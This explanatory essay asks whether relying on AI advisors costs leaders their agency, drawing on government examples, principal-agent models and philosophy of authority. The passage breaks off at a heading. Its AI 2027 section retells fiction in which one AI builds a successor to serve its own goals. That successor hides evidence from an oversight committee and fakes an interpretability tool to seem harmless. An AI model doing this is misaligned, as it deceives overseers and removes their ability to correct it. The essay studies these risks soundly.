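# Whether delegating analysis to AI advisors forfeits human agency

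## What is delegated to an AI advisor, and what is human agency?

An AI advisor is an AI system that gives assessments, options or recommendations to a person or group, such as a general or a cabinet, who keeps the right to decide. The principal is whoever delegates a task, and the delegate is the person, group or AI system that takes it on. Ministers already delegate analysis to civil servants, and commanders to intelligence officers. But AI advisors work much faster than either, and the people who receive their conclusions often have no practical way to redo the analysis.

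People disagree about whether leaders who depend on AI advisors still govern. The trap argument is that rivalry forces leaders to rely on AI analysis, and that they then no longer make the decisions themselves. The endorsement reply is that a principal that chooses in advance to delegate, for its own reasons, is exercising its agency, not forfeiting it. For example, a state that sets up an independent central bank arguably still governs itself. A fair part of the disagreement arises because the two sides use words like "decide" and "agency" in different senses.

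### The four steps of a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who studied how people work with automated systems, proposed that automation can apply to four broad kinds of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Each function can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a machine may do all of the gathering and none of the choosing.

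Suppose a country's rival sends warships toward an island that both claim. The ships will arrive in six hours. The country's national security council, a committee of ministers, military chiefs and intelligence heads, is deciding whether to protest through diplomats and wait, put its own forces on public alert, or send ships to block the way. An AI system has analyzed satellite images, tracking signals and intercepted messages, estimated how the rival would react to each response, and recommended the alert. The council's analysts can look over a few of the images, but they cannot reproduce the assessment in six hours and probably could not do so in six weeks.

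Formally, the council delegates only the gathering and analysis of information to the AI system. The council still votes on what to do, and the armed forces carry out its decision. The AI system's recommendation is not binding, so the council could reject it and send the ships.

Analysis and choice overlap. Ranking the three responses requires a person or a system to weigh the loss of an island against a small risk of war, and that weighing is already part of choosing. The weights are the council's own if it wrote them down beforehand, but if they came from the system's training, the council may not know what they are.

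Parasuraman and colleagues also cautioned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". With the system, the council members start from a conclusion and ask whether to trust it, whereas without it they would argue their way from reports to a conclusion. The two tasks call for different skills.

### Governments that already use AI advice

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. In September 2026 the cabinet approved a larger system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, with 32 specialised AI advisors. Under the plan in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three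 priorities for government*, the advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before the cabinet and make recommendations using approved sources. They also connect new topics to relevant past decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

All of that is gathering and analysis, plus recommendations. At the same meeting, however, the cabinet approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions with AI support, citing continuity and speed. That system goes beyond analysis and comes closer to deciding.

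US Central Command also uses AI advice, and by its own account people keep part of the analysis as well as the final decision. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, credits AI tools with helping leaders decide faster than the enemy can react in the war that began on 28 February 2026. He says humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Good Morning America (2026) reported that President Donald Trump drew the same line for lethal decisions in April. In Jewish World Review's *War games*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, Cooper's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, says AI tools help with the initial screening of incoming data, which frees human analysts for higher-level analysis and verification.

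Even so, the tempo was high. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long an officer spent on any one target, because planners draw up many strikes before a war starts and many officers work at once. But the pace is a reason to ask what a "final decision" involved.

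Some leaders use AI much more casually. Thanh Danh (2025) reported in *AI in government?* that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, quite often asks tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion, including whether his government should think the complete opposite. Such a second opinion supplements the staff's work and need not replace any of it.

### Formal and real authority

Cooper's assurance concerns the right to decide, but the person with that right may not control the result. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) develops an economic theory of this separation. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right. For example, the head of a hospital ward may sign a duty roster that a secretary draws up. She has formal authority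 because she could change any line, but if she never checks who works on Christmas Day, the secretary decides that in practice.

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, real authority depends on information. A superior who knows as much as the subordinate can spot a bad proposal and overrule it, while one who knows much less will often do best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes. They list overload and the urgency of the decision among the conditions that affect how much real authority subordinates have, and the council, with its six-hour deadline, faces both. A subordinate given more real authority shows more initiative, but the superior loses some control.

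The theory is about people, who put more work into proposals when they expect to get their way. An AI system may not respond to authority like that, so the gain in initiative might not carry over. The part about information probably does carry over. The council has all of the formal authority, and it keeps some real authority if one admiral knows the rival's fleet well enough to point out where the assessment goes wrong. If nobody in the room can tell a good assessment from a bad one, most of the real authority passes to the system without a vote.

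### Three senses of human agency

Human agency is people's ability, individually or through institutions, to set aims, choose between real options and revise the choice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American think tank, says agency matters because it lets people set and pursue everything else they value.

The definition is fairly intuitive for a single person. Someone wants to live near the sea, weighs two job offers on the coast, takes one and can quit later. An institution has no single mind, so its agency has to lie in its procedures. The council sets aims by debate, chooses by vote, and revises a choice when a later meeting or a new government reverses it. Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled this collective agency with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. They looked at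 how many humans and AIs belong to the coalitions that can settle a question, and how that mix changes over time.

People who argue about whether someone has kept their agency may mean any of three things. One is having the choice. The council has it if several responses are open and its vote decides which one happens. The options have to be real, and an advisor can affect them a good deal without voting. Boudreaux calls it "agenda control" when an AI shapes which options the humans see. If the system had dropped a fourth response before the meeting, such as a quiet offer to negotiate, the council would have had less of a choice than it thought.

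Agency can also mean making the choice for one's own reasons. A minister has her own reasons if she votes for the alert because she thinks the rival will back down when it sees resistance, and can explain why she thinks so. She doesn't if she votes for it because it was at the top of the page, but the answer is less clear if she votes for it because the system has been right in the last ten crises. The trap argument and the endorsement reply disagree mainly about cases like this last one.

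The last is getting the outcome one wants, which for the council means that the ships turn back and nobody fires.

The council could have some of these without the others. It might debate for five hours, reject the recommendation for reasons that every member understands, send its ships and end up in a war. It would have had the choice and made it for its own reasons, but got nothing it wanted. Or an automatic system might raise the alert before the council meets, and the rival might turn back, so that the council gets the outcome it wanted without choosing anything. Someone who complains that leaders lose their agency by following AI advice usually means that the leaders' reasons are no longer their own. Saying that the vote was free or that the crisis ended well does not really answer that complaint.

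Boudreaux says that in many ways his agency has grown with AI, since he can now write apps and build simulations that he never expected to manage. This is agency in the sense of getting the outcomes one wants. But he also worries about agency in the sense of having his own reasons. He writes down his ideas before he asks a model anything, because he fears that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

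Being able to revise a choice matters in all three senses, and it depends on more than what happens at a single meeting. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not establish a permanent loss of human influence, because people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A council that could go back to its own analysts next month is much better able to revise its choice than one that let them all go, even if both approve the same recommendation tonight.

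### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Writers of scenarios about advanced AI use another pair of terms for what people hand over to AI systems. People make a trust handoff when they put AI systems in a position to do grave harm and trust them not to. A programmer makes a small one when she lets an AI system write most of a program, if the system could plant a security hole that she would never notice. People make a decision handoff when they let AI systems decide, either openly or by always approving what the systems recommend. The same programmer makes a small one when she stops thinking about how to organise the program and accepts each suggestion.

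People can trust a delegate and still not want it to decide for them. A charity's board may be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or refuse to leave when dismissed. The board may still not want him to set the charity's direction, because his values or appetite for risk differ from the board's. An honest and obedient AI system could be a poor choice to make decisions for the same reason.

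Neither handoff has a clear boundary. The employees of almost any company could ruin it if they all acted together, but so many incentives and checks stand in the way that it would be odd to say the shareholders have made a trust handoff to them. Asking how much an AI system could get away with is usually more useful than asking whether a handoff has happened.

The council makes a sizeable trust handoff as soon as it depends on the system for information about the rival's fleet, because false information could lead it into a war. Whether it also makes a decision handoff depends on how it behaves across repeated crises, so a single approval is not enough to tell. Twenty approvals in a row suggest a decision handoff, but the council could also have examined twenty sound recommendations and agreed with each of them.

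Demands for human control do not always distinguish between these things. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He was most worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, which would be a trust handoff on an enormous scale. He did not single out AI advice to cabinets, but his proposals in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also apply to advisors. Britain wants to turn these proposals into an international agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. They include openness about risks, independent checks on developers, beneficial use, and AI that does what people want, with people able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The council can step in by voting the recommendation down, but it would find it much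 harder to tell whether the assessment has gone wrong, because the ships are on their way and it has no means of reproducing the assessment.

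## Why might relying on AI advisors be a trap?

The trap argument rarely appears whole in one place, because different writers have supplied different parts of it. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Rivals with AI systems act faster than unaided humans can work out what is happening.
2. A leader who declines AI analysis loses ground to those rivals.
3. A leader who accepts AI analysis can't check it in time.
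4. Leaders normally follow a recommendation that they can't check.
5. If leaders normally follow an advisor's recommendations unchecked, the advisor decides.
6. So a leader with such rivals either loses ground or lets the AI advisor decide.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical. They may hold for missile defence but fail for pension reform, where a government can take a year to decide, and they may become truer as AI systems improve. Premise 5 is about what counts as deciding, which is a conceptual question that no experiment could settle. Without it, "the AI decides" doesn't follow from "they always approve", though people often infer one from the other. A driver who obeys every instruction from a navigation app lets the app choose the turns, but she still picked the destination. Someone who makes the endorsement reply can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth.

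The argument depends on leaders having rivals and on the advice being hard to check. Without rivals, a leader could spend six weeks on the analysis, and if the advice could be checked in ten minutes, the leader could use it and still decide.

### Pressure from rivals

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that people who refuse to delegate to AI lose ground. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can protest, resign or refuse an order. As AI systems take over the work, the state needs people less, much as a state with oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers. People could then gradually lose their influence, even if no AI system schemes against anyone and each one does what its operator asks.

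Leaders would go along with this in large part because of competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that cede substantial control to AI systems. They expect the same of states that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation. They also describe pressures that don't depend on competition. AI administrators may be cheaper in the long run, and rulers may like officials who don't take bribes or build their own following.

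Politicians, for example, would still officially make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) made a similar argument before ChatGPT existed. In its story, some states slow AI down and quickly fall behind economically and militarily. People elsewhere can't agree on whether anything has gone wrong, because for a while they really do get richer.

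In the Redwood Research essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes the same pressure to delegate, writing that avoiding deference becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as AI systems improve. Under what he calls full deference, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, handle outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. He thinks this would be hugely risky in a rush and would much prefer to buy time. If people can't buy time, though, he thinks full deference is probably their best strategy, provided that they defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. He wants those systems to remain open to correction by humans, and he wants humans to keep long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. So someone can accept most of the empirical premises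 behind the trap argument and still conclude that leaders should delegate.

These writers inferred the pressure from incentives and did not measure it, and their reasoning is more convincing for some versions of premise 2 than for others. A leader could refuse AI analysis, use it but have people check it before acting, or use it and act at once. It is easy to believe that the leader who refuses falls behind. The trap argument works only if the leader who checks also falls behind, and that depends on how long the checking takes and how much harm a mistake would do. US Central Command says its analysts still did verification during the fast-moving war with Iran.

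Rivals also set the pace for each other, so they could slow down together. If both sides in the island crisis took a day to check their analysis, neither would lose ground. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published as a recommendation by AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the means as slower research, more transparency from AI labs, and power spread across more companies and countries. The plan concerns how AI is built, not who briefs a cabinet, but a slower race would give leaders more time to learn how to check their advisors. No single national security council can bring that about, so premise 2 may be true for each leader acting alone even if leaders acting together could make it false.

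### Advice that nobody can check

A leader may fail to check advice because the time is too short or because the question is too hard. The council in the island crisis has both problems. With more time, it could look at more of the satellite images and send an aircraft to see whether the ships are where the system puts them. But more time would not give it a comparable way to check how the rival would react to a blockade that never takes place.

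Greenblatt worries most about questions where feedback is poor or absent and people can't judge the AI's output well. Much of strategy involves such questions. For example, if the council raises the alert and the ships turn back, it may not be able to tell whether the alert was the reason.

People could have another AI system check an advisor's work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that human review of AI decisions may come to depend on more AI in this way. Christiano explains why that may not be enough. A system that checks other systems has to understand something they don't, and once people need AI to do the checking, the checkers may have the same faults as the systems they check. This seems to me a good reason not to rely on a single type of checker, but a weaker reason to give up on checking. A second system from another developer might still catch an honest mistake that the council's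 analysts would miss.

Christiano also gives a reason to expect bad advice to look good. Developers can most easily train AI systems on goals they can measure over short periods. It is easier to measure whether a briefing persuaded a minister than whether it helped her learn the truth, and easier to reduce her feeling of uncertainty than to increase her knowledge. A system trained this way could leave ministers more and more satisfied while its advice got worse. Christiano imagines investors who want to use their profits to change the world but end up surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they have done so.

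Experiments on how often people accept AI advice can partly test premise 4, that leaders normally follow advice they can't check. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this, even if leaders are neither lazy nor gullible.

### Why a sensible leader approves without checking

Aghion and Tirole built their theory of formal and real authority around a simple model. A principal and a delegate face at least three possible projects, which look identical at the start, and they can also do nothing, which is worth zero to both. At least one project is so bad that neither would pick blindly. The principal keeps formal authority. The model then runs as follows:

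1. The principal investigates. With probability E she learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing.
2. The delegate also investigates, and learns what every project is worth with probability e.
3. The delegate, if it has learned anything, recommends its own favourite.
4. If the principal knows what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite and gets her best payoff, B.
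5. If only the delegate knows, she approves its recommendation. On average she gets a share α of her best payoff, where α is above 0 and at most 1.
6. If neither knows, they do nothing.

The share α measures how well the delegate's interests match hers. She approves in step 5 because αB is more than nothing, and picking blindly would be worse than both. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

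EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The first term covers the cases where she knows enough to choose, and the second covers those where she approves. The delegate has real authority when it has enough information to choose and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose B is 100. A council with good analysts and a mediocre AI advisor might have E = 0.6 and e = 0.7. Some years later, most of the analysts have left and the advisor is excellent, so E = 0.05 and e = 0.95.

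| | E = 0.6, e = 0.7 | E = 0.05, e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Council picks for itself | 60% | 5% |
| Advisor has real authority | 28% | about 90% |
| Nobody knows, so nothing happens | 12% | about 5% |
| Council's payoff if α = 0.9 | 85.2 | about 86.2 |
| Council's payoff if α = 0.8 | 82.4 | 77.2 |

With α = 0.9, for example, the council starts with 60 from its own choices and 0.28 × 90 = 25.2 from the advisor's. It ends with 5 from its own choices and about 81.2 from the advisor's.

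So the council can get better results while losing control. At α = 0.9, it gives up nearly all of its real authority and does slightly better. It gives up exactly as much at α = 0.8 but does worse, and it gains from the change only if α is above about 0.88. A council that looked only at its results would see no problem at α = 0.9, and it would also save the cost of its analysts, which the table leaves out.

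In the model, the better the advisor gets, the less reason the council has to pay for people who could judge it, so the council might drift from the first column to the second. The council gets 100 if it learns what the options are worth, and otherwise can expect eαB from the advisor. When e = 0.7 and α = 0.9, eαB is 63, so knowing is worth 37. When e rises to 0.95, the advisor delivers 85.5 on average and knowing is worth only 14.5. A human subordinate raises e by showing more initiative when he has more authority, but a newer version of the advisor could raise e without that extra initiative.

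Deadlines make approval more likely still. In another version of the model, the principal starts to investigate only after the delegate has made its proposal, and every delay costs her some of the project's value. Aghion and Tirole have in mind a product that a competitor will soon make obsolete. A six-hour crisis works in the same way if the value of any response shrinks steadily to nothing over the six hours. Leaving aside the small effect of discounting, the council should start checking only if

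hT > α/(1 − α),

where T is the time left and h is the rate at which its analysts find answers (one an hour if they need an hour on average, with the same chance of success at every moment). With six hours left and α = 0.9, checking is worthwhile only if the analysts would need less than 40 minutes on average. With α = 0.8 they could need up to 90 minutes. If they would need six weeks, the council should approve at once unless α is below about 0.6%, which means that it should accept almost any advice at all.

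### What the model takes for granted

That last result looks absurd because the model assumes that the delegate's favourite option is never worse for the principal than doing nothing, though it may be worth only a little to her. Aghion and Tirole mention that a delegate with formal authority might make very bad decisions for the principal in some situations, and they give this as a possible reason for her to keep that authority. But keeping the right to refuse doesn't help her much if she can't recognise those situations.

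The principal in the model also knows α, whereas a council with a new AI advisor doesn't. Suppose the advisor's favourite is worth 90 to the council in 99 crises out of 100, and in the other one it leads to a war worth −2,000. Its average value is about 69. Moving from the first column of the table to the second would cut the council's payoff from about 79 to about 67. The council would still have an 82% chance of approving twenty recommendations without a war, and until one happened it would think that α was 0.9 and that the move had raised its payoff by a point. If Christiano is right that developers train systems towards what is easy to measure, this sort of mistake could be common.

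A principal who knows nothing may still have some power. Aghion and Tirole discuss a case where one of the serious projects would harm her, and the delegate can show her evidence she can verify on sight. She can then refuse to approve anything until the delegate has ruled out the harmful project. Similarly, the council could refuse to send ships until the system produced, for example, photographs showing that the rival's missiles were still in storage. This works for dangers that evidence can rule out, so it would help less with a forecast of the rival's reaction.

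They also treat α as fixed, but note that a principal might raise it by choosing and training her subordinates well or by limiting what they may do. Much of the disagreement about AI advisors is over whether anyone can do this reliably.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains the fullest picture of leaders who approve nearly everything without deciding much themselves. It is a story in the form of a forecast, and Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain relies on an AI system, Agent-4, for its research. In October 2027, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may have goals of its own and ask it to stop all use of the system inside the company. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese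 competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. That is a real decision by most standards, although made under pressure. The members hear from both sides, and one changed vote would have produced a tie.

The committee then loses its real authority. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. It also works out what would make the committee trust it more, and supplies that. For example, it builds a fake tool for reading the thoughts of AI systems, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. People can still read all the code but can't understand it.

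Senior officials soon talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and those who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. By mid-2028 the committee has all the formal authority it had at the start, and Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations".

As with the council's twenty approvals, the approval rate alone doesn't show who is in charge. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. If Agent-5 had proposed only what a well-informed committee would have wanted, the committee could have approved everything and still been in control. In the story, the committee isn't in control, because its members would have voted differently if Agent-5 had not managed the evidence.

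The "slowdown" ending is in some ways a better test of the trap argument, because the American AI systems in it are honest. One of them, Safer-3, runs as 400,000 copies that think at 75 times human speed, so a six-hour deadline would give each copy the equivalent of 450 hours. The copies keep reports ready on the hundred questions leaders are most likely to ask. When leaders ask for a way forward, Safer-3 sets out three options: do nothing and let China overtake them, race to win, or make a deal. The President has a real choice among them, although an AI system wrote the list, and he chooses to race after talking to his human advisors and the committee.

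A few months later, American delegates at a summit with China get advice through earpieces from Safer-3's successor, and the AI systems on both sides in effect steer the talks. The two systems then negotiate a treaty between themselves. The American one reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, and both governments agree to the result. An honest advisor can therefore gain a great deal of real authority too. But the committee members still settle some matters by arguing among themselves, such as whether both candidates for president should get the same help from AI. They agree on equal access, partly from idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle.

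The story is useful as a check that the premises fit together, but it isn't evidence that they are true, because the writers chose the facts, including how good Agent-5 is at hiding things. Leaders could lose nearly all of their real authority without anyone staging a coup or changing a law.

### A president briefed only by an AI

Suppose a president makes every decision himself, but everything he knows about them comes from briefings by Agent-4. He doesn't simply approve its recommendations, and he may not even ask for any. In discussions of trust handoff and decision handoff, someone has suggested that this is a decision handoff in disguise.

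Relying on an AI advisor may weaken people's control over a decision even when they set the rule for making it. Imagine that a national security council has a written rule to choose the strongest response that carries less than a 2% risk of war. Its AI advisor puts the risk of sending ships at 1.5%, so the council sends them. Had the advisor put the risk at 2.5%, the council would have raised the alert instead. The council wrote the rule and applied it faithfully, but its decision depended on an estimate it couldn't check.

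On the other hand, people often rely on information from others without handing over their decisions. A mayor may cancel the fireworks whenever the forecaster predicts a storm, but it would be strange to say that the forecaster runs the city's events. The forecaster's opinion of fireworks doesn't affect her forecast, and by the next morning the mayor knows whether it rained. If she skewed her forecasts to stop the fireworks because she hated the noise, she would be making the decision herself.

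So the suggestion seems right about an advisor that selects facts to influence the decision, but overstated about one that would report the same facts whichever way the decision went. Agent-4 in the story is the first kind, but the president couldn't tell the two apart without another source of information.

### Four things a leader could lose

People who say that leaders will lose control to AI advisors may mean any of four losses, and those who call relying on AI advisors a trap tend not to distinguish between them.

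One reason is that the choice to delegate may be forced. If a council's rivals already plan with an AI advisor, the council may have no acceptable alternative to using one too. It loses agency in this way on the day it adopts the advisor, even if the advice turns out to be easy to check. An agreement with the rivals would help, whereas clearer briefings would not. Whether a choice under such pressure still counts as a choice is a further question.

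Control through information, by contrast, doesn't depend on rivals or deadlines. Even at a company with little competition and no urgent decisions, the board can lose control if it hears only from the chief executive. The board also needs a source of information that the chief executive doesn't manage.

Leaders may also be unable to check advice even when nobody is trying to steer them. An honest advisor can still make a serious mistake about a rival's fleet, and a council that can't judge the assessment will approve the mistake as readily as sound advice. More time helps if the deadline is the problem, but if the question is too hard for the council, the council needs people or tools that can judge the answer.

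The last loss is the ability to stop relying on AI advisors. The word "trap" suggests this loss, but none of the numbered premises mentions it. Kulveit and colleagues explain how it could happen: when people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop investing in the human skills for it, and this can begin well before AI has fully taken over. A council might adopt an advisor freely, have several independent sources and check every assessment with a second AI system, and still find after ten years that it no longer employs anyone who could manage a crisis without AI.

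## Can handing over a decision be an exercise of agency?

A council that adopts an AI advisor after a proper debate, for reasons its members can state, has made at least that decision itself. According to the endorsement reply, the decisions it later makes by following the advisor are also its own, because it chose to make them that way. Philosophers have long argued about whether one choice can make later decisions the chooser's own, though they mostly considered delegation to kings, parliaments and doctors.

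### Wolff on obedience

Robert Paul Wolff argues in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that obedience is incompatible with autonomy. He holds that people are responsible for what they do, and that taking this responsibility means working out what one ought to do, which involves gathering knowledge, examining one's motives, predicting outcomes and criticising principles. A person who does this is autonomous. To obey someone is to do as he says because he says it, so anyone who obeys has stopped working out what to do and has given up autonomy, at least on that matter. Wolff concludes that hardly any state could have a right to its citizens' obedience.

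His view allows a good deal of cooperation. A passenger on a sinking ship may do everything the captain orders because confusion would drown people, and she would do the same if another passenger had taken charge. She complies for her own reasons, so in his sense she isn't obeying. An autonomous person may also take advice, as long as he judges for himself whether it is good.

An AI advisor gives no orders, but the council would find it hard to meet that proviso about advice. Wolff thinks people should learn about moral matters as mathematicians learn from each other, by following an argument they didn't think of themselves, and not as readers learn from an explorer, by taking his word for things they can't see. Nobody would blame the council for trusting an AI system about where the rival's ships are. But the recommendation to raise the alert also contains a judgement about how much risk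 of war the island is worth, and a council that accepts that judgement unexamined is taking a moral view on trust. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* describes a similar recent objection, that people who adopt moral beliefs on someone else's word fail in their duty to form those beliefs themselves.

Wolff says that a patient who commits herself to whatever treatment her doctor prescribes reasonably forfeits her autonomy about her health. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. So he could agree that the council should follow a good advisor and object only to calling this an exercise of autonomy. He also thinks that people can't forfeit their responsibility, even when they forfeit their autonomy, so the council's members would still have to answer for the war if they approved a blockade without reading the assessment.

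He is stricter about public affairs. He thinks American citizens are obliged to learn enough science to follow the debates on nuclear policy and reach their own conclusions, though he admits that the obstacles may be insurmountable. A possible reason for treating doctors differently is that patients mostly want the same thing from them, while citizens disagree about what nuclear weapons are for. In that respect, advice to a national security council seems closer to nuclear policy than to medicine.

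Wolff also describes a kind of delegation that preserves full autonomy. All the members of a community might vote for a set of principles for settling economic disputes, which a board then applies. A member who loses his case has to accept the ruling, but he stays autonomous under the board's authority because the principles came from his own will. Someone who sends a proxy to a meeting with instructions on how to vote is in much the same position. But someone who promises to obey whatever a parliament enacts becomes a willing subject, even if he happens to like the laws.

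The board and the proxy each have a mandate, which sets out the delegate's goal, scope and limits. A council could perhaps delegate to an AI system in the same way, if its members had all agreed on principles specific enough to settle most cases. An instruction only to "protect the national interest" would give the system almost no guidance.

### Raz's answer to Wolff

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz agreed that people should act on their own judgement, but denied that following an authority has to conflict with this. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) lays out Raz's theory, called the service conception because it holds that authorities are legitimate only if they serve the people who follow them.

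The main test is the normal justification thesis: one person normally has authority over another if accepting his directives would help her comply with the reasons that already apply to her better than trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, a patient already has reason to take the dose that will cure her without poisoning her. If she is more likely to take that dose by following her doctor than by reading pharmacology papers, the doctor passes the test. His directives should also rest mainly on her reasons, so a doctor who prescribes whatever earns him a commission fails this second requirement even if the pills work.

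The pre-emption thesis is about what she should do once she has a directive. Raz thinks the directive should replace her own weighing of the reasons rather than count as one more item to weigh. He compares it to a court's verdict, after which the parties can't bring the same dispute again. Some arithmetic makes this view more plausible, though it sounds servile.

Suppose a council keeps facing yes-or-no questions, such as whether a rival will back down after a warning. Its AI advisor is right 90% of the time, the council is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the advisor is right in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3), and only the council is right in 7% (0.1 × 0.7), so when they disagree, the advisor is right about four times out of five. If the council overrules the advisor whenever they disagree, it will be right 70% of the time, the same as if it had no advisor. To benefit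 from the better advice, it has to give up its own view in cases where that view seems correct to it.

The council can still do better by overruling the advisor on questions where it knows more. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) gives Raz's example of a pharmacologist, who need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe but should defer to it on other matters. On this view, authority varies by subject, so an AI advisor might have it over the council's estimates of fuel and sailing times but not over its judgment of a foreign minister whom two members have known for twenty years.

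Raz adds an independence condition because, on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A panel of experts might choose better spouses for people than they would choose themselves, but most people would still rather make the choice. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their projects and relationships. A state might make a similar claim about choosing what it is willing to fight for.

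When all these conditions hold, Raz thinks people can exercise their autonomy wisely by seeing that "in certain matters one would do best to abide by the authority of another". He says the same about taking advice and using technical devices. A person who relies on them keeps her "ultimate self-reliance", because she used her own judgement in deciding to rely on them.

This is close to the endorsement reply, but Raz gives much less weight to consent. According to Kirby, he thinks consent can at most make up the difference when an authority falls just short of the other conditions. On his view, a council that votes unanimously to follow a bad advisor gives it no authority. So for the endorsement reply to work, the council's advance choice must be good as well as free, at least in the sense that the council will act better on its own reasons by following the advisor.

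### Knowing which advisor to follow

An advisor might be good enough without anyone being able to know it. Kirby asks whether Raz's theory requires people to believe that an authority is legitimate, and finds passages that support each answer. If belief isn't required, an authority could be legitimate for someone who had no idea it was, and it would be odd to say that her own judgement had led her to follow it. So Raz's claim about self-reliance, on which the endorsement reply depends, holds only if belief is required.

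In his later work, Raz says that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, through an inquiry that goes further when more is at stake. Placani doubts that they often can, partly because Raz's test gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, which is different from a reason to believe that it is. This may matter less for advisors, which don't claim a right to obedience as states do. A council can ask whether following the advisor works better without asking whether the advisor has a right to be obeyed.

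The gap between believing something and acting on it is also useful, though, because it leaves room to check. Placani recounts the philosopher Michael Bratman's example of someone who believes a very tall ladder is stable but won't take this for granted until she has checked, because so much depends on it. Similarly, a council can believe an assessment and still check it before acting on it.

She also worries that people may be unable to compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for themselves. Raz concedes this and accepts the uncomfortable result that sometimes there may be no answer to whether someone is subject to an authority. Her remaining doubt is that Raz never fully explains the "right reason" that authorities are meant to help people follow. She needs some idea of what a correct decision would be to test whether an authority improves someone's decisions.

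That last doubt seems the most serious for AI advisors in strategy, where a council gets little feedback. Even if the council could score each recommendation as right or wrong, an advisor that is right only 80% of the time would have about an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right. A perfect record over ten crises would therefore be fairly weak evidence that an advisor is excellent, though it would be good evidence that the advisor isn't terrible.

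Quigley attacks the pre-emption thesis from the opposite direction, with cases where a non-expert can see that an authority is making a mistake. During a pandemic, a government divides the country into districts and forbids travel between them. A woman lives at the edge of one district, and someone she loves is ill and suffering a few streets away in the next. She is no expert on epidemics and agrees that the government should set the rules, yet it seems clear that she should go. The pre-emption thesis implies that she may not, because the rule excludes her own reasons for going. The thesis could allow exceptions, but then she would have to consider whether each case is one, and the rule would exclude little.

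Quigley replaces exclusion with a habit of obedience, which people follow automatically until something prompts them to stop and think. This seems a better model for a council than Raz's. A diplomat who spoke to the rival's foreign minister an hour ago may know an important fact the advisor lacks, and a council with the right habit would follow the advisor on most nights but stop when she raised her hand. How well this works depends on people's ability to notice when to break the habit, and no argument can guarantee that ability.

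Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, weighs Raz against Wolff and argues that even if Raz's theory succeeds, the tension between authority and autonomy remains. One aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. A council that follows its advisor, for instance, keeps its judgement about whom to rely on but gives up some of its judgement about what to do tonight. Gur also cites the psychologist Stanley Milgram's remark that the most far-reaching consequence of submitting to authority is that people lose their sense of responsibility, and he names the military as a place where this danger is especially clear. His assessment seems right, and it means that delegation can be both an exercise of agency and a partial loss of it.

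### Ulysses and the mast

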